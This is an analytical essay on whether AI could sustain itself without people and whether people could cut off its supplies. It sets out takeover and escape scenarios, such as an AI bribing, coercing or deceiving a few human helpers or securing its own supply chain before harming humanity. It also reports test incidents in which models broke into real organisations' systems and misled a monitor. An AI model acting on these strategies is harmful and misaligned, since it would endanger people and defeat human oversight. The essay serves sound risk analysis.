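Most of these robots don't do the kind of work that a self-sufficient population would need. In Counterpoint Research's count for the first half of 2026, more than 60% were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. The largest maker, AGIBOT, expects to have around 1,000 robots in one operator's theme parks by the end of the year. ITHome reports that factory and warehouse robots are still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer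 growth expected in the first half of 2027. Smart Analytics Global says that more than 70% of shipments were for industrial and commercial use. This seems to contradict Counterpoint's count, but Smart Analytics Global may class robots that companies hire out as performers as commercial.

None of these figures covers how long the robots last or what they cost to repair, which is what Lee most wants to know. He did make a concession that helps Cotra, saying he thinks very cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

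### What chip workers know

Lee also considers what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again, because thousands of workers know things that aren't in the textbooks, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would have the same problem.

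Cotra has two replies. First, companies would already have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating a skilled worker's job is profitable. Second, AI may become so good at learning that it could read the manuals, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. The second reply is harder to assess, because trial and error at a chip plant uses up wafers, machine time and electricity, and an AI population that had just lost its human workers might be short of these. However, Lee's example is extreme, since it assumes that AI learned nothing from the workers before they vanished.

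A pay dispute in April 2026 provided some rare evidence of how much chip plants still need people. Many workers at Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, skipped one overnight shift to attend a protest. The union said that output fell by 58% at Samsung's foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, and by 18% at its memory lines, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that the drop ranged from 3.2% to 33.1% across memory lines.

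These numbers come from the union, which had an interest in large ones. Even so, an 18% drop doesn't mean that a memory plant could produce 82% of its usual output with nobody there. Some staff presumably stayed at work, and the shift lasted only eight hours, whereas unrepaired faults accumulate over time. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung thought a planned 18-day strike by nearly 45,000 workers could shut production completely. The company began feeding fewer wafers into its lines beforehand, because stopping partway through means scrapping wafers that cost $20,000 each. A last-minute pay deal averted the strike.

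Samsung (2026) plans to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, and Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026) describes a goal of chip plants with no staff by the same year. Samsung says that on the packaging lines it has already converted, where machines put finished chips into protective cases, production staff fell by about 85% and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90%. Those lines are only a fraction of its packaging, and packaging is much easier than etching wafers. In March 2026, Asia Business Daily described a Samsung video in which a mobile robot delivers parts to a humanoid robot, which then checks a faulty machine. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three companies, normally rivals, are working on shared charging standards for the robots in their plants.

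A plant with nobody inside could still depend on many people elsewhere. Samsung, for example, used to need a technician on site when certain machines failed. It now shares data with more than 60 equipment suppliers so that they can diagnose faults remotely, but it still depends on the suppliers' engineers and the people who make the spare parts.

### The last few percent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of most jobs and hire people for the rest. In many factories, a specialised robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and needs only someone to bring it a box of parts. The remaining work is also spread all over the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the job, that person has to be in Chile.

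Automating most of the work may not reduce the number of workers. Suppose 10 million people build and maintain AI hardware, and robots take over 99% of the work. The industry then needs only 100,000 people, but if lower costs allow it to grow a hundredfold, it needs 10 million again.

An AI population without people would have to do every essential task itself. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of essential task, and robots have a 99.9% chance of being able to do each one. If the chances are independent, there is only about a 37% chance that robots can do all of them. But the chances probably aren't independent. In intellectual work, programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with a special method for each, but coding, essay writing and answering history questions later improved together because one kind of model learned all of them. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same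 pattern. If general-purpose robots arrive in this way, the thousandth task may be about as easy as the rest. Even if robots can't do a few of the tasks, the AIs might survive by finding other methods or materials.

Lee and Cotra also watch for different evidence. Lee would pay attention to humanoid robots, since specialised machines tend to leave a role for people. He would move his forecast earlier if the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots improved faster than he expects. Cotra looks for any automation of the AI supply chain, humanoid or not, and at graphs of progress in robotic hands. She would push back her timeline for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next two or three years.

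### Would anyone pay for it?

Collier suggested that chip plants have a much stronger reason to automate than Starship did. Lee wasn't sure. Automating a plant would save wages, but he didn't see why it would be hugely profitable unless the plant also made chips much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce, and efforts to build plants in the United States keep running short of trained staff. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but wondered whether the real shortage was of experts, whose knowledge is hard to write down, rather than manual workers.

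Cotra seems to have the better argument about chips. The companies' plans for 2030 show that they consider automation worth a lot of money, and strikes give them another reason to automate. It is less clear who would pay to automate everything else. Collier pointed out that chip making depends on thousands of other products, and their makers may have little to gain from replacing a few workers. Even a chip company doesn't need to replace its last few technicians. Cutting a plant's workforce from 1,000 to ten saves nearly all the wages, but the plant becomes independent of people only when the last ten are replaced. If Cotra is right, the same general-purpose robots can do those last jobs at almost no extra cost, but if Lee is right, automating them takes expensive special engineering that nobody has a commercial reason to buy.

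### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. AI far more intelligent than any person might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. These machines could repair themselves and use common elements like carbon and oxygen, so they wouldn't need mines, chip plants or a power grid. Cotra finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely.

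Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a solution, but he compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in many ways, yet nobody knows how to make a machine that uses as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch. Making something that heals like a finger might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Living things show that self-copying machines are possible, but not how long it would take to invent one. Current evidence on robots and factories has almost no bearing on this route, so judgments about it depend mostly on how much faster one expects superhuman AI to make discoveries.

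### How many people does AI need now?

Self-sufficiency in Cotra's strict sense would probably arrive late, so she also proposes tracking how many people it takes to sustain the AI population, which would change earlier. She guesses that it takes tens of millions today, and Lee agreed, but neither has done a detailed count. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, including what people and robots do at each step in places such as TSMC's plants and power stations, and then repeat the count over time.

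A count of the people AI depends on could include everyone who now does that work, or only the smallest number who would be enough. The second number is probably much lower, because many chip workers make parts for phones and cars, and AI could run on fewer new chips if it stopped growing. It also matters whether the workers need special skills. Lee can imagine AI running a whole society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras, a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't accept it. Cotra thinks that with millions of robots, the number of people could fall to thousands.

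If AI systems came to need only thousands of people, that would matter because the tens of millions they would otherwise need are very hard to control. Those millions live in many countries, work for competing companies, and include many groups that could each cause serious trouble by stopping work. An AI could coerce or bribe a few thousand people much more easily, or find willing helpers, and could perhaps keep them at a handful of sites. Cotra therefore wants to know whether the number needed is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Yamakawa argues that AI's dependence on people gives them something to bargain with. That advantage would presumably shrink as the number fell.

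AI systems are probably still a long way from being able to survive without people. If their supply chain needed 30 million people today, an 85% cut across all of it, like the one Samsung reports on its converted packaging lines, would leave 4.5 million. Five such cuts in a row would leave about 2,300. The total can also hide weak points, because a thousand people with rare skills, any of whom could halt production, would have more power than a thousand whom the AI could easily replace.

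### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look as deadly as everyone dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, replied that if this happened in a society like ours, the AI would probably not survive either. People run the power grid and make its spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, in which only a few companies can do each step.

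To get a feel for the numbers, suppose a sixth of the chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after n years is

(5/6)^n

which is about a third after six years and a ninth after twelve. If the chips instead all wore out on schedule, nearly all would be gone after seven.

Loss of electricity would be a problem much sooner than chip failure. At the same failure rate, more than 99% of the chips would still work two weeks after everyone died, but many of their data centres would probably have no power. Estimates in online discussions of how long the grid would last range from days to months. An AI could prepare by storing fuel or by running a data centre off the grid from its own nuclear plant, but it would still need someone to repair the plant.

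AI Impacts considers several objections. An AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself, but unless it tested this first, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove this risk, since most people have good hands and still can't make a chip. The AI could test the skills beforehand, but people would notice an AI running its own chip plant much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need all of them, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a small group.

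Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the usual argument for why an AI would kill people assumes it has long-term goals, which would give it a reason to stay running. This is a good reply to that argument, but it doesn't rule out an AI that kills people for some other reason or misjudges what it needs. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide is still a problem.

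A comment on the LessWrong version of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI) objects that an AI able to kill everyone at once would have foreseen that it might not survive without people, and would have secured its independence first. That seems right for a very capable AI, but it supports the view that such an AI would spend time building up its own supply chain, which is when people would have the best chance of noticing. Another comment expects that the path to self-sufficiency that takes a greedy AI the least time and the fewest resources would involve keeping some people alive, possibly for several generations.

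### Rebuilding from scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive with much less than a working industrial economy. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI remains, with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots look for more chips and panels, and each chip and panel they find can together run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and there are decent chips in ordinary houses and hundreds of millions in data centres. For about $20,000, students have built fingerless robots that can vacuum and cook a meal.

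Byrnes accepts that the AIs would take a long time to make chips again, but he thinks they would have enough time. They could also use a simpler process, electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. Its machines are much easier to build than those in today's leading plants, but they are far too slow to be profitable. An AI with no competitors could make up for their slowness by filling square kilometres of warehouse with them.

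A critic replied that robots and solar-powered chips are products of long supply chains and would start to fail within weeks or months once modern industry stopped. The critic had also assumed that the AI needed the power grid. When Byrnes pointed out that it could use the solar panel instead, the critic accepted that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. They still disagreed about how long it would take, and the critic was thinking in terms of centuries. Another sceptic doubted that the robots could multiply at all, because each generation built from car parts would be less reliable and precise than the last, and building it would wear out the original robots.

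This last doubt seems the most serious, because it brings back the question of whether a robot can replace itself before it breaks. If each generation of robots broke down sooner and took longer to build the next, the population would eventually shrink even with unlimited scrap. Byrnes could reply that the AIs would get better at building robots over time, and that they would start with many good ones if people had made millions by then.

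The scavenged chips would give the AIs more time than AI Impacts' figure suggests. Byrnes expects them to keep the chips cool and free of dust, and he cites reports that chips can last for decades. If careful handling cut the failure rate from a sixth of the chips a year to 3%, a third of them would remain after about 36 years instead of six. The AIs would still be depending on what people had left behind, so they would count as self-sufficient under Cotra's definition only if they could restart chip production before the supply ran out.

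Byrnes's scenario also assumes that an AI as capable as von Neumann could run on one chip. The strongest models today need far more hardware, and the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested on household devices made mistakes when combining the steps of copying themselves. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less computing. If he is right, a few surviving robots and solar panels would be much more dangerous than they are now. Otherwise, the AI would need large data centres and the power to run them from the first day.

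## Does the difference vanish once AI can do every task?

Most of the obstacles to AI surviving without people are missing skills. Robots can't yet repair one another, and no AI knows everything that chip technicians know. So perhaps saying that AI depends on people just means that there are tasks it can't do yet.

1. Whatever an AI system needs from people, from money to new chips, comes from work that people do.
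2. All of that work consists of tasks.
3. A system that can do every task can do those tasks.
4. Such a system could therefore provide for itself, and the difference between task capability and independence disappears.

There is some evidence that the difference shrinks as models improve. In January 2026, Cotra cited running a vending machine at a profit as an example of useful cognitive work that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. By June, the co-founder of Andon Labs thought people could hardly do better than the agent running Anthropic's machine, though people had also improved its tools. Cotra attributes agents' trouble with long, open-ended projects to weaknesses in long-term memory and in learning on the job, and doubts that better software around the model would be enough to fix this. If Cotra is right, better models might close much of the gap without anyone trying to make them independent.

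An AI that can do every task could supply most of its own materials, because the materials for one task are mostly the products of other tasks. If it needed cable to repair power lines, it could make the cable, smelt the copper and mine the ore. It would depend only on things that nobody makes, such as sunlight and ore. The objection is therefore right that a population of AIs already doing all this work would provide for itself. It is less clear that AIs able to do this work would actually do it.

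### Being able to do a job and having it

Cotra grants that self-sufficiency is "not just a matter of pure capabilities". AI might be able to run its whole supply chain but never do so, because people kept some of the jobs. This has happened on a small scale. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes how NASA did not fully trust the early Mars rovers to act by themselves, because a failure would have been so costly. A large team of engineers directed them closely instead, and the rovers never fully used their abilities.

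Cotra expects the delay in the AI industry to be short because the industry is not heavily regulated, people in it like new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that automated too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the chain already, so newer ones could fit into existing workflows. Caution may last longer where one mistake is ruinous, as it did with the rovers, but NASA, unlike chip makers, had no competitor about to overtake it.

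Most of the objection still stands, because this reply makes the difference between task capability and independence only temporary. But the difference would last beyond the day AI acquires the skills, and people could prolong it on purpose, for example by requiring human staff at power plants.

### What skill doesn't bring with it

Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

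where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people delegate to it, k for its coordination with other systems and organisations, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They don't specify the function F, so this is closer to a checklist than a calculation. Still, it makes clear that improving c does not automatically change anything else on the list.

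Skill can help an AI system get the things it needs when they are products of work, such as money, cable and chips. It helps much less with permissions, such as a legal identity, a lease or the right to sign a contract, because other people have to grant them. Mona could not qualify for a BankID, however good it became at running the café in Stockholm. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that only people answer for the consequences of what a machine does and decide how much authority to give it.

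Agents can sometimes get around limits on their permissions. A human partner could own the company on paper, or an agent could lie about who it is. Cotra thinks AIs might manipulate or coerce people into building infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that operators may expand a system's role over time, so the initial limits on its access are a poor guide to later ones. Permissions are a real but imperfect barrier, and an agent that gets around them still depends on its accomplices or on nobody checking.

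Physical capital is a different kind of barrier because anyone with enough money can buy it. Suppose a chip plant costs $20 billion and the invented agent makes an average profit of $15 a day. One agent would need more than three and a half million years to save that much. A million of them would need less than four years, if they could find a million customers a day. Capital is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a large population of copies than for a few.

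This reply to the objection is strongest for economic self-sufficiency, where an agent has to trade with people who can refuse. It is much weaker for physical self-sufficiency. In Cotra's hypothetical test, everyone has died, so the AI wouldn't need to lease a power plant from anyone.

### The time it takes to build

Even a system that had every skill and faced no opposition would have to build the robots, mines and power stations. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He compares this to Waymo, whose driverless cars already work, though it will be years before most taxis are driverless because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

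Greater skill could shorten the wait. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, that is ten years, the low end of Lee's range. If very capable AI designed better factories and cut the doubling time to two months, the same growth would take 20 months. Some wait would probably remain, because robots can't double much faster than factories can make their parts.

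The objection still holds in the long run. In the meantime, the system would run on electricity and chips that people supply, and people could see the factories being built. How much that helps depends on the doubling time, since 20 months is not long for governments to agree on a response.

### What "every task" usually means

People who say that AI will soon match humans at everything often mean cognitive tasks, which evaluators test one at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, covers well-scoped tasks that test the mental abilities of a well-educated person. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, so a system could meet the definition and still be unable to change a fuse. The paper describes its subject as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and does not treat its scores as a direct predictor of automation.

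Being able to do any one task also doesn't mean being able to do them all at once. Suppose AI's supply chain needs 30 million full-time workers, and there are enough computers and robots to run 100,000 copies of a system at human speed. Each copy could do any job in the chain, but together they would fill only one job in 300, a shortage that testing a single copy would not reveal.

This doesn't refute the objection, which is about a system that really can do every task, but it shows that "can" is ambiguous. If it means that the system could do each task given the equipment, it doesn't follow that the system could provide for itself, because it might not have the equipment. If it means that the system could do all the tasks now, at the necessary scale, with what it already controls, the conclusion does follow. But then the premise already includes the system having the robots, factories and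 access it needs, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. The objection is therefore strongest as a prediction that skill will eventually bring control of the equipment, and the evidence for that prediction is mixed.

### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Arguments about AI risk often start from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so it matters what the term includes. Many definitions mention only cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving around. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a stricter version, which requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals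 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Other definitions include autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks current systems may have one or two of these, but only humans combine all three at a high level.

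In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, accepted a podcast host's suggestion that AGI would be an AI able to start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. He added that the host "didn't say forever", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money*. Cotra's own milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, resembles a working definition of AGI that she credits to Vitalik Buterin.

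The table compares how much further an argument for loss of control has to go once a system meets each definition.

| Definition | What it establishes | What the argument still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: nearly any cognitive task | The system can work out what to do | That people let it act and give it access, and that they could not or would not cut off its supplies in time |
| OpenAI: highly autonomous, and better than people at most valuable work | It acts with little supervision and could probably earn money | That it would control what it earns, and that people could not or would not cut off its supplies in time |
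| Aguirre: autonomy, generality and intelligence together | It acts independently in many fields | That its owners could not or would not switch it off in time |
| Huang: runs a billion-dollar company, however briefly | It can earn a lot at least once | That the income would last, and that the system would control it |
| Cotra: survives if everyone dies | It needs nothing from people | That it would act against people |

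Including autonomy in the definition shortens the argument for risk, because nobody has to explain why the system would be acting without close supervision. But this is only operational autonomy. A company could own an AGI that meets OpenAI's definition, pay for its computers and collect everything it earned. The definition also requires a system to outperform people at only "most" valuable work, so a system could do so at nine-tenths of that work and still depend entirely on the people who do the rest. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's internal roadmap, which runs from chatbots at level 1 to organisations at level 5. Even a level 5 system could be a tool with no lasting identity of its own.

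Aguirre argues that people can govern "tool AI", which doesn't combine all three properties, much as they govern other powerful technologies, but that there is no meaningful way to control superhuman AI that does combine them. He wants governments to cap the computing used to train and run AI, and thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The cap would work only while AI depends on people for its chips, and this external provisioning is not one of the three properties.

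If he included provisioning in the definition, he could distinguish an AGI whose owner can unplug it from one that nobody can unplug. He would then need to explain why owners wouldn't unplug the first kind. His answer is that people will hand power to AI or AI will take it, but this is a claim about how people and institutions would behave, and it doesn't follow from the three properties.

These ambiguities affect how to read the announcements of 2026. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Brockman had earlier that year described AGI as able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Huang's example was an agent that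 makes a viral app worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away", and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. By either standard, AGI could arrive without any AI being able to provide for itself.

### Lasting without skill

A system can persist with very little skill. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years, though they can't do any human job. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread for decades before anyone had a capable language model. Import AI describes a research prototype of a worm that runs its AI models on the processors of the computers it infects.

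Hintze's experiments with tiny self-replicating language models illustrate that what helps a system last can be different from what makes it useful. In one line of descent, Hintze selected the models for copying themselves accurately and with little computing. The computing needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the models lost their attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another, because they could copy themselves without it. Another line began with a model that could answer 100 factual questions. Hintze didn't select for knowledge, and after 300 steps the model's descendant answered only 84. These models were far too small for us to learn much from them about today's leading systems.

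An agent can also be highly capable without being independent. A surgeon relies on farms, water pipes and a power grid, and would be in serious trouble within days if all of them failed. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a US Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous. But he depends on his team for things that one person can't do, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy.

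A defender of the objection can reply that the surgeon and the SEAL each have only some skills, while the objection concerns a system that has all of them. This is fair, and humanity does survive largely because of its skills. But skills are not enough by themselves, since a person who had mastered every trade would still starve alone on a bare rock.

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency is the ability of something to take care of itself. They argue that neither guarantees the other. The distinction is still in use, for example in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). However, Bradshaw and colleagues use "self-sufficiency" in a different sense when they credit a thermostat with an admirable degree of it. Someone has to supply the thermostat's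 electricity, so the word there means being able to do a job unaided. The objection also shifts between these two meanings, from doing every job unaided to needing nothing from anyone.

### Every organism needs an environment

Hintze considers a version of this problem when asking whether a language model could count as alive. One definition of life requires a self-sustaining system capable of evolution, and a critic could say language models don't meet it because they depend on machines and code they didn't make. Hintze answers that no known organism builds itself from scratch. All need building blocks, energy, space and a physics that allows them to reproduce the way they do. Humans need a mate and essential amino acids, which their bodies can't make. Viruses use the host cell's entire machinery for metabolism and replication. Even the self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John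 von Neumann designed on paper depend on the rules of the grid they occupy.

In Hintze's experiments, the sandbox serves as the environment. It applies the same rules to every model and never inspects a genome or determines what an offspring will be. Hintze compares it to physics and chemistry for a cell, or to the host cell for a virus.

The argument makes a convincing case that something can be self-sustaining and still depend on other things. If self-sustaining things could have no needs, none would exist, and it would be pointless to ask whether AI is one. But the argument doesn't make all kinds of dependence equal. Nobody can switch off the sun a plant needs, whereas Hintze could have stopped the sandbox at any moment, and a cloud company can close an account.

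It is therefore more useful to ask which supplies a system needs, who controls them and how easily the system could replace them. The answers vary a lot, even among systems that all need some supplies.

| System | One supply it needs | Who controls it | How easily could it find a replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil bacterium | Nutrients | Nobody | Often easily, a short distance away |
| Computer worm | Insecure machines | Many owners, most of them unaware | Easily, until owners fix the flaw |
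| Person in a city | Food | Many competing farms and shops | Easily, with money |
| Commercial AI agent | The account it runs on | One company | Usually only if a person sets up another |
| Large AI population | New advanced chips | A few companies and their suppliers | Probably not for years |

Task capability mainly affects the last column. An agent that can get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, as a small model did in Zhou and Freeman's tests, has more computers to choose from. One that can earn money in several trades is less exposed to a single platform's rules. So the objection is right that skill reduces dependence, probably fastest for supplies that many people offer and few guard. Skill reduces dependence on chips much more slowly, because a system would have to replace an industry.

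## Can an AI that depends on people still cause a catastrophe?

An AI that runs on other people's chips and electricity can still do a lot of harm before its supplies run out. Whoever controls a supply can cut it off, whatever the system's values and without its cooperation, but they have to act in time. This safeguard is largely reliable for an agent that runs on one server and one account.

### When cutting off the supply works

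Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching a model off is practical and effective when it runs on known machines. They doubt that an off switch is enough in other settings, because several conditions must hold for it to work.

1. Someone has to notice the danger. Tests can miss behaviour that appears only in use, and AI systems may make too many decisions too quickly for people to check.
2. Someone has to trace it to its source. The activity may involve several systems, companies and countries, and stopping one copy may leave the others running.
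3. Someone needs the authority to stop it.
4. That person or organisation has to be able to bear the cost. If banks or hospitals rely on the system, switching it off causes harm too.

These conditions take time to meet. A cut-off prevents the harm only if

t_notice + t_trace + t_decide + t_reserve < t_harm

The first three terms are the times people take to notice the danger, trace it and decide to act. The fourth, t_reserve, is how long the system can run on what it already has, and t_harm is how long it needs to do the damage. Automatic limits can shorten the first three because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem.

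The reserve is almost nothing for a cloud account but years for new chips, so withholding chips would be useless against an attack that takes a week.

Stopping a leading model can be quick. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until July 1. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) uses this episode to show that being able to shut down a model leaves largely open who should have the power to do so, and on what evidence. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. The shutdown was also easy in practice, because everyone knew which company ran the models and Fable 5 had been public for only three days.

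Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nobody stopped the system, though nearly all of those systems presumably depended on people for everything. Where a stop was possible, the main thing missing was legal authority for harms such as fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, and technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

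The 80% doesn't measure how often off switches fail, because some harms, such as a published deepfake, may be complete before anyone can act, and the database may omit systems that people stop before any damage occurs. Perez also found that people were more likely to stop systems with greater autonomy.

People may fail to stop an obvious danger even when there is a marked button that anyone is allowed to press. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. He died ten days later. Perez describes how riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button.

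Once an AI system has spread, the main difficulty in shutting it down is tracing it. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, but nobody knows whether it is technically feasible to shut down one that has spread widely across personal computers. The paper suggests further research into last resorts, including shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These might stop the AI but would also take hospitals and water pumps offline.

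A capable agent might also resist being stopped. Perez points out that, unlike a train, which resists only through momentum, an agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and try to defeat it, as some agents have done in controlled tests. Cutting off an outside supply works better against this than a stop command because it doesn't rely on the agent to obey.

### How a dependent system stays supplied

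People may keep supplying a dangerous system with what it needs, probably most often because it is useful and they don't know it is dangerous, or because the danger falls on somebody else. Suppose a system earns its owner $10 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion disaster. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so society would be better off without the system. But if the owner could lose at most $500 million, its expected loss is only $5 million a year, and the owner makes money by leaving the system on.

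Some users want to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Closing an account is a real example of cutting off supply, and it evidently works against users the company detects, but a user who loses one account may still be able to open another elsewhere or run a model with public weights.

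An AI could also pay or persuade people to help it. It would need far fewer helpers than the size of its supply chain suggests, because most people in that chain would sell to any customer. A power company, for example, doesn't ask what a data centre is computing. The AI would only have to recruit or deceive the few people who rent the building, sign the contracts and might otherwise notice something odd.

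An AI could coerce some of the same people through blackmail or threats. This is riskier for the AI, because anyone it threatens may report it. Bribery carries a similar risk, but a well-paid helper who thinks the employer is an ordinary company has nothing to report.

Finally, the people an AI depends on may also be unable to do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make it more practical to shut the system down, but they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

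These reasons can follow one another. A company might adopt a system because it saves money, dismiss the people who used to do the work, and discover the danger only when nobody is left who could take over. None of these reasons is needed for a system that runs secretly on other people's devices, as in Zhou and Freeman's tests, because the owners pay to run it without knowing.

### What happened in Anthropic's security tests

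In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

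- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name. It downloaded the company's data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a real company's systems, and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

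All of these models depended on Anthropic and its partner for the task, the computers and the money. In each run, a single copy worked for about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign of coordination, concealment or any goal beyond the assigned exercise. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a service it needed, failed, and found a free one instead.

Anthropic or its partner could have ended any of the runs immediately, but nobody knew there was a reason to. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed it, and a later search of 481 million transcripts found it in August. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations Anthropic had been able to reach by July had not noticed anything either. In the inequality above, t_harm was at most a day and a half,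 and t_notice for the January incident was about seven months.

Automatic monitoring can fail at the same point. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it was misled by the model's repeated written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. However, the classifiers on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three of the incidents that the company studied in depth, and its newer blocking monitors catch this kind of behaviour reliably. The tests ran without such safeguards because their purpose was to measure what the models could do.

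In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. By its September report, it had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

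The incident at OpenAI in July involved more agents and ended differently. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a test, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So a victim can sometimes protect itself without controlling the attacker's supplies or even finding the attacker. This helps when one company is the target, but much less when an attack reaches thousands of organisations with weaker defences.

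The damage in all these cases was limited, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes, but they are strong evidence that a system can act far outside its intended bounds while its developer pays for everything. They also show a danger that METR's finding about small rogue deployments does not quite cover, because these models did their damage during authorised runs and never needed to hide or keep themselves running.

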